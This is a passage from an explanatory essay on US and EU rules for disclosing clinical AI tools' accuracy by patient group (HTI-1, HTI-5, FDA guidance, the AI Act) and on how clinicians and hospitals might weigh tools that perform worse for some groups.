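HTI-1 required less than Mitchell and colleagues asked for. It didn't prescribe a measure of fairness, so a developer could comply without stating the tool's sensitivity for each group. Developers could also comply by stating that they had no results from outside testing, though even from that a hospital would know to do its own testing.

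The information had to be in plain language, but it didn't have to be on the screen where a doctor saw the prediction. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers could put it behind a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published just before the requirement took effect, urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

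HTI-1 didn't cover a lesion classifier that a clinic bought separately or a chatbot on a patient's phone.

### Why the government is removing the label

ONC announced a rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. HTI-5 ends the duty to provide source attributes for prediction tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it also ends a duty to manage the tools' risks.

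ONC originally proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The agency kept its plan to remove the label, although a large majority of those who commented on the label opposed removing it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the rule.

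The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes and answers the reasons ONC gave in its proposal. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one, and no research showing that the labels helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well. It also expected developers to innovate more without the requirement, and noted their complaint that competitors outside the certification program didn't have to provide labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and civil-rights law.

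The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the changes, not just the end of the label. Some of the developers' complaints about cost were about a separate HTI-1 requirement that their software support prediction tools using any item on a standard list of patient data. ASTP/ONC gives a patient's type of phone number as an example of an item that such tools are unlikely to need. The agency could have dropped that requirement and kept the label.

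The complaint about competitors is more convincing. If two companies sell sepsis alerts to the same hospital, it is hard to see why only the one that also sells the health record should have to describe its alert. But the government could also fix this by requiring a label from both. The American College of Radiology asked ONC to coordinate with the FDA on another way to inform users if ONC removed the labels.

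### Did anyone use the labels?

ONC's argument depends on a lack of evidence, but there had been little time to collect any. ONC published its proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start providing the labels. A study of whether labels change what hospitals buy usually takes longer than that.

Counting how often people open a label should be much easier. In the same proposal, ONC cited software companies' figures on how often clinicians used another certified feature, which helps them reconcile a patient's records from different providers. Customers of Epic, one of the largest of these companies, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for source attributes.

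Whether to keep the requirement depends on how much hospitals would still learn if the law didn't require labels, so even a very low count wouldn't settle the question. ONC proposed to stop requiring the reconciliation feature too, partly because it was so widely used that developers would probably keep it anyway. WEDI, a health technology industry group, warned that developers may drop functions over time once certification no longer requires them, TechTarget reports. A developer has less reason to keep a label that reveals a product's weaknesses than a feature its customers use every day.

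According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters on the proposal argued that the label's main readers were always the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, rather than clinicians treating patients. A purchasing committee might read a label only once, but its decision could affect every patient at the hospital.

Results by group could be very useful to such a committee. Suppose it must choose between the tool from the earlier example, which is 95% accurate for group A and 65% for group B, and a second tool that is 88% accurate for both. If a tenth of the patients in the developers' tests belonged to group B, the developers would report overall accuracies of 92% and 88%, and the committee would probably buy the first tool. But if half of the hospital's patients belong to group B, the first tool will be right only 80% of the time. With the results for each group, the committee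 would know to buy the second.

The experiments on stated accuracy don't test this use of a label, because a committee choosing a product doesn't have to judge individual answers.

There is little evidence that committees used the labels this way. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. But people who join such a coalition probably care about transparency more than most, and even people who think a label is important may not read it. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This is better evidence of demand, though it also suggests that some hospitals can get a card without a federal requirement.

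In 2022, before the labels existed, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the tools they bought. Many hospitals relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and reported that sellers kept important information secret. In February 2026, more than a year after the labels became compulsory, the California Department of Justice wrote that hospitals still lacked insight into how developers built their models. Perhaps the labels left out too much, or hospitals didn't know about them, or the hospitals were thinking of products that HTI-1 didn't cover.

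ONC treats the possibility that clinicians can't understand the labels as a reason to remove them, while California treats it as a reason to improve them. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes keeping the disclosures, making them machine-readable, and combining them with continuous monitoring of the tools in use.

After 28 December, hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require it in their purchase contracts, and again with every update. A large hospital group may get it this way, but a small clinic has less power to insist. Other laws restrict what developers may claim. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products. Such laws can punish a developer for publishing a false accuracy figure, but they don't generally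 require developers to publish accuracy figures.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA regulates medical devices, including programs that diagnose disease from images. Its binding labelling rules require instructions for safe use and warnings about relevant hazards, but have no general requirement to state accuracy for each demographic group.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended more than that. It advised developers of AI devices to describe performance for relevant groups of patients in the labelling, and suggested a model card as one way to present it. But FDA guidance is only a recommendation, even when final, and the reviews of authorised devices showed that developers often leave such results out of their public summaries.

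In its draft guidance on pulse oximeters, the FDA asks for tests on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, instead of the ten required by the international standard. The guidance covers only oximeters sold for medical use. Many oximeters that people buy for themselves are sold as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review.

Many prediction tools in health records don't go through FDA review, so HTI-5 leaves a gap that the FDA doesn't fill. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify.

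This condition helps users catch some mistakes but not others. If a tool recommends a drug because of a test result, a doctor can check whether the result is correct and whether it justifies the drug. But reviewing the reasons for one recommendation won't reveal that the tool misses a third of cases in one group of patients.

### The duty of hospitals not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A regulation under it applies this ban to the tools that hospitals and doctors use to make decisions about patients' care. Hospitals and doctors must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. HTI-5 doesn't change these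 duties, which apply to care providers rather than to developers as such.

A hospital could do all of this and still not discover that a program works badly for some patients. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined underestimated Black patients' needs without using race as an input. CheXzero could detect patients' sex, age and, less reliably, race from X-rays alone. A list of tools that use race as an input would omit both programs. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to them, but a hospital can act on the ban only if it knows about the problem. The California Department of Justice found that some hospitals had removed race from their data without reporting any check on how this affected bias.

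The source attributes could have helped clinicians comply with the civil-rights rule, because they described the patients in the training data and any measures of fairness. ONC itself told clinicians this in 2024. California argues that removing the labels will therefore make compliance harder.

Without a label, a hospital may also find it easier to argue that it had no warning that a tool was much less accurate for one group. When the government issued the civil-rights rule in 2024, it said it might consider what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination when judging whether the hospital had made reasonable efforts. A hospital can hardly claim it had no warning if the label reported the difference in accuracy.

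### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, has put the duty to inform users in a general law on AI. Under Article 13 of its AI Act, the instructions for a system that the Act classes as high-risk must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used.

The words "when appropriate" leave developers some room to omit results by group. The technical documents they prepare for regulators must cover the system's accuracy for specific groups without that qualification, so a regulator could see a figure that a hospital never receives. The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system. Article 13 doesn't require the hospital to pass them on to patients, so a patient may never learn what they contain.

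Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand what the systems can and can't do, override them, and remain aware of automation bias, a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias, though. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people warned that AI can be biased made almost as many errors as people who received no warning.

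Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. A second check helps more when one officer was careless than when both officers only compare the two faces.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, with different dates for different kinds of system.

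| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as face recognition by police and the triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A program that helps diagnose skin cancer would normally need such an assessment, so the later date, August 2028, applies to it. Until then, EU medical device law requires the instructions to state a device's performance and the patients it is for, but not its accuracy for each group. A program already on the market by that date will have to meet the new duties only if its developer significantly changes its design.

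Articles 13 and 14 may not apply directly to medical devices either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the Act where such requirements would apply only if the EU also wrote them into its medical device rules.

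## What should a clinician do when a system is less accurate for some patients?

Suppose the developer of the dermatologist's program now publishes its results by skin tone. Among 1,000 patients, the program finds 68 of 80 cancers in lighter-skinned patients (85%) but only 12 of 20 in darker-skinned patients (60%). Whether the dermatologist should still use it for darker-skinned patients depends on how well she can diagnose them without it and what else she can do for them.

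### What each option costs

Suppose a clinician working alone finds 75% of cancers in both groups and clears 80% of healthy patients, while the program clears 90% of them (these figures are invented). Every patient she or the program flags has a biopsy.

| Option | Darker skin: cancers found (of 20) | Darker skin: needless biopsies | Lighter skin: cancers found (of 80) | Lighter skin: needless biopsies |
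|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the program for everyone | 12 | 18 | 68 | 72 |
| Also examine the darker-skinned patients it clears | 18 | 50 | 68 | 72 |
| Lower its threshold for darker skin | 17 | 56 | 68 | 72 |
| Biopsy every darker-skinned patient | 20 | 180 | 68 | 72 |
| Use it for lighter skin only | 15 | 36 | 68 | 72 |
| Withhold it from everyone | 15 | 36 | 60 | 144 |

Clinicians find the fewest cancers in darker-skinned patients when they follow the program for everyone. Withholding it from everyone helps darker-skinned patients no more than withholding it only from them, and it leads to eight more missed cancers and 72 more needless biopsies among lighter-skinned patients.

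If the dermatologist also examines the 170 darker-skinned patients whom the program clears, she finds six of the eight cancers it missed, assuming that her errors and the program's are independent. They may tend to miss the same lesions, in which case she would find fewer. The two together would still find at least the 15 cancers she would find alone, unless the program's "benign" result makes her less careful. She could guard against that by making her own diagnosis before she sees the program's result, but then she would have to examine all 200 patients.

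Lowering the threshold takes less of her time, though the developer would probably have to do it. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves with the same spread, raising sensitivity from 60% to 85% lowers specificity from 90% to 69%. The program then finds five more cancers and causes about 38 more needless biopsies. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about seven and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy.

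Sweden's bowel cancer screening measures blood in the stool, and people above a threshold usually have a colonoscopy. At any given threshold, the test misses more cancers in women, who tend to have less blood in their stool, so Sweden set the threshold at 40 micrograms per gram for women and 80 for men. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, report that this made detection more equal but led to more colonoscopies that found no cancer. They recommend the approach for AI when the follow-up test carries little risk and a clinician checks the result. In a trial they cite, none of about 12,000 people who had a colonoscopy had a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. Hospitals also need enough staff and equipment for the extra tests.

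Sweden could have made detection more equal without extra colonoscopies by raising the threshold for men, but screening would then have missed more cancers in men. Philosophers call this levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a program's answers with coin tosses would also narrow a gap in accuracy. For example, a program that is 95% accurate for group A and 65% for group B would be 65% accurate for both if coin tosses replaced two thirds of its answers about group A.

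### When a less accurate tool is still worth using

In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) imagine an algorithm that screens for serious diabetic eye disease. Trained graders find 90% of cases. The algorithm finds 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. This creates a gap between the groups, but the algorithm still finds seven more of every 100 cases in the first group than the graders would. If it found only 89% in that group, using it for everyone would give the group worse care than before, so the hospital should use it only for other patients.

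The dermatologist's program falls below her own standard for darker-skinned patients, but another clinic might have no dermatologist. If a family doctor there would find only eight of the 20 cancers and the program would find 12, withholding the program would leave four more undetected. So two clinics can reasonably make different decisions based on the same published figure.

A doctor can also follow a program for some patients in a group and overrule it for others. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model a doctor choosing between two treatments. Let α be the probability, in her judgement, that the first treatment is right, and ρ the AI's accuracy for the patient's group. If the AI recommends the second treatment, the probability that the first is right becomes

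α(1 − ρ) / (α(1 − ρ) + (1 − α)ρ).

This is above one half only if α is larger than ρ. She should therefore keep her own answer if her confidence in it is higher than the AI's accuracy for that group. A doctor who is 80% sure should accept the answer of an AI that is 95% accurate for the patient's group, but not of one that is 65% accurate. This assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and that the AI is as accurate on cases she finds difficult as on the rest.

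### Should a hospital withhold a tool from one group?

The best-known defence of selective deployment, which means releasing a tool only to the groups it serves well, is Vandersluis and Savulescu's *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024). The paper compares this approach with releasing the tool to everyone at once and with delaying it until it works for everyone.

Vandersluis and Savulescu's first example is a Cambridge program that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. Only one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, and data on women are a poor guide to the disease in men. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that withholding the program from women would harm them without helping any man, and that using it for men could lead to the wrong treatment.

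Melanoma in dark-skinned patients is a harder case, because past injustice may be one reason the data are missing. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, a skin app from Google. Only 46 of the 16,530 cases used to train its underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to test it, involved the darkest skin type. Too little has been published to show whether the app harmed dark-skinned users, so Vandersluis and Savulescu ask what Google should have done if it did. They compare excluding dark-skinned people from the app with turning them away from an emergency department. A hospital could end its exclusion by changing its policy, but Google couldn't immediately supply an accurate program without the data. They conclude that if the app did dark-skinned patients more harm than good, there would be a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while Google urgently gathered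 more data. Google should then explain the exclusion openly, and excluded patients should get easier access to doctors. But if the app helped dark-skinned patients overall, everyone should have access to it and be told its sensitivity and diagnostic specificity for each group.

In *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) doubt that developers know which groups a tool serves well. Tests during development usually show a tool at its best, so even the favoured group may benefit much less than it seems. This is a good reason to test a tool before using it on anyone, but not a reason to delay its use once good tests have shown that it benefits one group.

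*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better average results aren't enough if the patients left worse off already suffer from injustice. This is a strong objection to giving everyone a tool that harms some of them, but a weaker one to selective deployment, which leaves the excluded patients' care unchanged, at least at first.

Excluded patients could later get worse care because doctors may lose the skills these patients still depend on, warns Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*. This is a particular concern for patients with rare diseases, whom the program may never serve. The worry has some support from the study in which doctors whose clinics had adopted AI found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before.

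Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that selective deployment could also weaken the pressure to fix a tool, because a company could build a version that works for the majority and vaguely promise to include everyone else later. They want regulators to require a good scientific reason for excluding patients and a timely plan to include them. Without such rules, a temporary exclusion could easily become permanent.

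If withholding the tool from everyone made the developer fix it sooner, the excluded group would benefit from the delay. In the dermatologist's clinic, withholding the program from lighter-skinned patients means missing eight more cancers per 1,000 patients. A repaired program that found 85% of cancers in darker-skinned patients would find two more than she does alone. Withholding the program for a year would therefore have to bring the repair forward by more than four years to find as many cancers as it missed. Someone who gives priority to worse-off patients, as Vandersluis and Savulescu do to a limited degree, would accept a smaller gain. The balance would also change if the groups were closer in size, and Vandersluis and Savulescu caution against applying their conclusions to common diseases such as diabetes.

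Legal pressure can have unwanted effects too. In Luan and colleagues' model, doctors are liable when they follow wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient from a tool that is less accurate for such patients. Moderate liability leads doctors to use the tool less for those patients, even when it would help them. The developer improves the tool's accuracy for them only when liability is higher. Requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the developer may meet the requirement mostly by making the tool worse for the advantaged group. These results come from a mathematical model, not from data on doctors or developers.

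Withholding a tool from a group of patients makes most sense when it adds nothing to the doctor's own examination, or when doctors can't help being falsely reassured by its results. Otherwise, if the clinic has time, using the tool and also examining the patients it clears protects them better.

### Objections to acting on group figures

Racial categories are crude, and a patient of mixed ancestry may fit none of them. Using them in medical calculations can also cause errors. For years, the equation doctors used to estimate kidney function from a blood test included a correction for Black patients. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*, the correction made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Doctors no longer use the correction, but AI trained on old records may still reproduce the error.

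A lower cancer threshold for one group is also a correction by group, but it gives patients more tests, whereas the kidney correction could hide their disease. When a clinic knows which trait causes the errors, it can use that trait instead of race. For example, it can measure skin tone with a light meter, as Martin and colleagues did in their oximeter study, even if the patient has mixed ancestry. This doesn't work for a chest X-ray program if nobody knows why it misses more disease in Black patients. Abdulrahman and Trengove would allow adjustments by race to improve care for groups that the health system has served badly, but they wouldn't treat those adjustments as evidence of innate differences.

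Figures for small groups can be badly wrong. With 12 of 20 cancers found, the program's true sensitivity for darker skin could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. At 78%, it would find slightly more cancers than the dermatologist does alone, so withholding it because of the 60% figure could be a mistake. Having the dermatologist examine the patients the program clears is safer, because if their errors are independent, the two together find more cancers than the dermatologist alone anywhere in that range. Hospitals can also require stronger evidence before making a permanent change. *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies* checked a tool for choosing diabetes drugs across Britain's main ethnic groups, and used a formal test to decide whether the tool needed updating. Its estimates were less precise for the Black group, which was smaller. *What makes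 clinical machine learning fair?* argues that developers needn't correct a very small gap, even a statistically significant one, since it is unlikely to put anyone at a real disadvantage.

An unfavourable figure might also make clinicians distrust a tool too much for a whole group. If graders heard only that the eye-disease algorithm was "less accurate" for one group, they might go back to grading those patients themselves, and find 90% of cases instead of 97%. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, primary-care physicians apparently rejected more of an AI's correct suggestions on dark skin, even though they had been given no such warning. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing clinicians the tool's accuracy for the group beside their own, though nobody appears to have tested this.

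A program could avoid using group labels by abstaining when its confidence for a patient is low. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, describe several ways to do this, including software that detects patients unlike those in the training data. They warn that these methods can fail for the same patients as the program does, and recommend always involving a clinician when the result directly affects a patient.

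*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows why neither method is enough alone. It describes groups of patients for whom a program did badly but who had no recorded trait in common, so figures by sex, age or race would have missed them. In one such group, the program's confidence was consistently too high, so confidence scores would have missed the problem too. The paper recommends that an expert examine such cases for a shared feature. If there is none, the program can still refer similar patients to a doctor.

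### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A developer's accuracy figures may not hold at another hospital. *Comprehensive Symptom Prediction in Inpatients With Acute Psychiatric Disorders* notes that even models built on large international trials often do no better than chance on completely independent data. Many researchers therefore recommend local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it.

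The hospital can start by running the program on past cases and comparing its answers with the final diagnoses. It needs reliable diagnoses for patients whom doctors sent home, not only for those who had a biopsy, or it will overlook many missed cancers. It can then run the program on new patients without showing anyone the results, which Gallifant and colleagues call silent evaluation. Because doctors decide without seeing the program's advice, the hospital can also measure their accuracy for each group on the same patients. The dermatologist needs that comparison to choose among her options.

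Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* proposes treating a developer's claims as promises that the hospital checks before and during use. For each group of patients, the hospital would check the program's accuracy and whether its confidence scores are well calibrated. It would also check whether the program becomes less confident about unfamiliar patients. The hospital would agree in advance which results should lead it to correct the program or stop using it. For example, a significant rise in calibration error could trigger a review.

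Few clinics can do all this alone. The dermatologist's clinic sees 20 cancers in darker-skinned patients for every 1,000 patients, so it would need about 7,000 patients to collect the 139 cases that a reasonably precise estimate can require. *Medical AI across Data Regimes to Promote Proactive Health* reports that the World Health Organization wants developers and health services to re-evaluate AI whenever they use it in a new setting or for different groups. It adds that places without good computer systems, skilled staff and steady funding struggle to maintain AI tools at all. Patients who are poorly represented in the training data may therefore depend on the hospitals least able to check the tool. Several small clinics could pool their cases, or a national health service could do the testing for them.

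### How accurate do people want medical AI to be?

Doctors and the public tend to want AI to be better than people. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. One question described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need urgent care.

| | Emergencies correctly referred (of 100) | Other patients needlessly referred (of 100) |
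|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 84 | 66 |
| Minimum standard for AI: doctors | 95 | 50 |
| Minimum standard for AI: public | 100 | 50 |

Only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, so the results may not represent either group well. The public's standard is also very hard for a useful system to meet. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that a program could catch every serious illness simply by calling all patients ill. Such a program would be useless because it would never identify a healthy patient.

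A hospital that adopted either standard could reject a helpful tool. An AI that caught 90 of 100 emergencies would fail both standards, even if it caught six more than the nurse and made no more needless referrals. The survey doesn't show whether people would accept a tool that met their standard for most patients but not for one group. An earlier Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues (2021) suggests they would at least want someone to check for such differences. Testing for discrimination was the third most important factor to the public, after a doctor's final responsibility for the decision and an explanation of the AI's advice.
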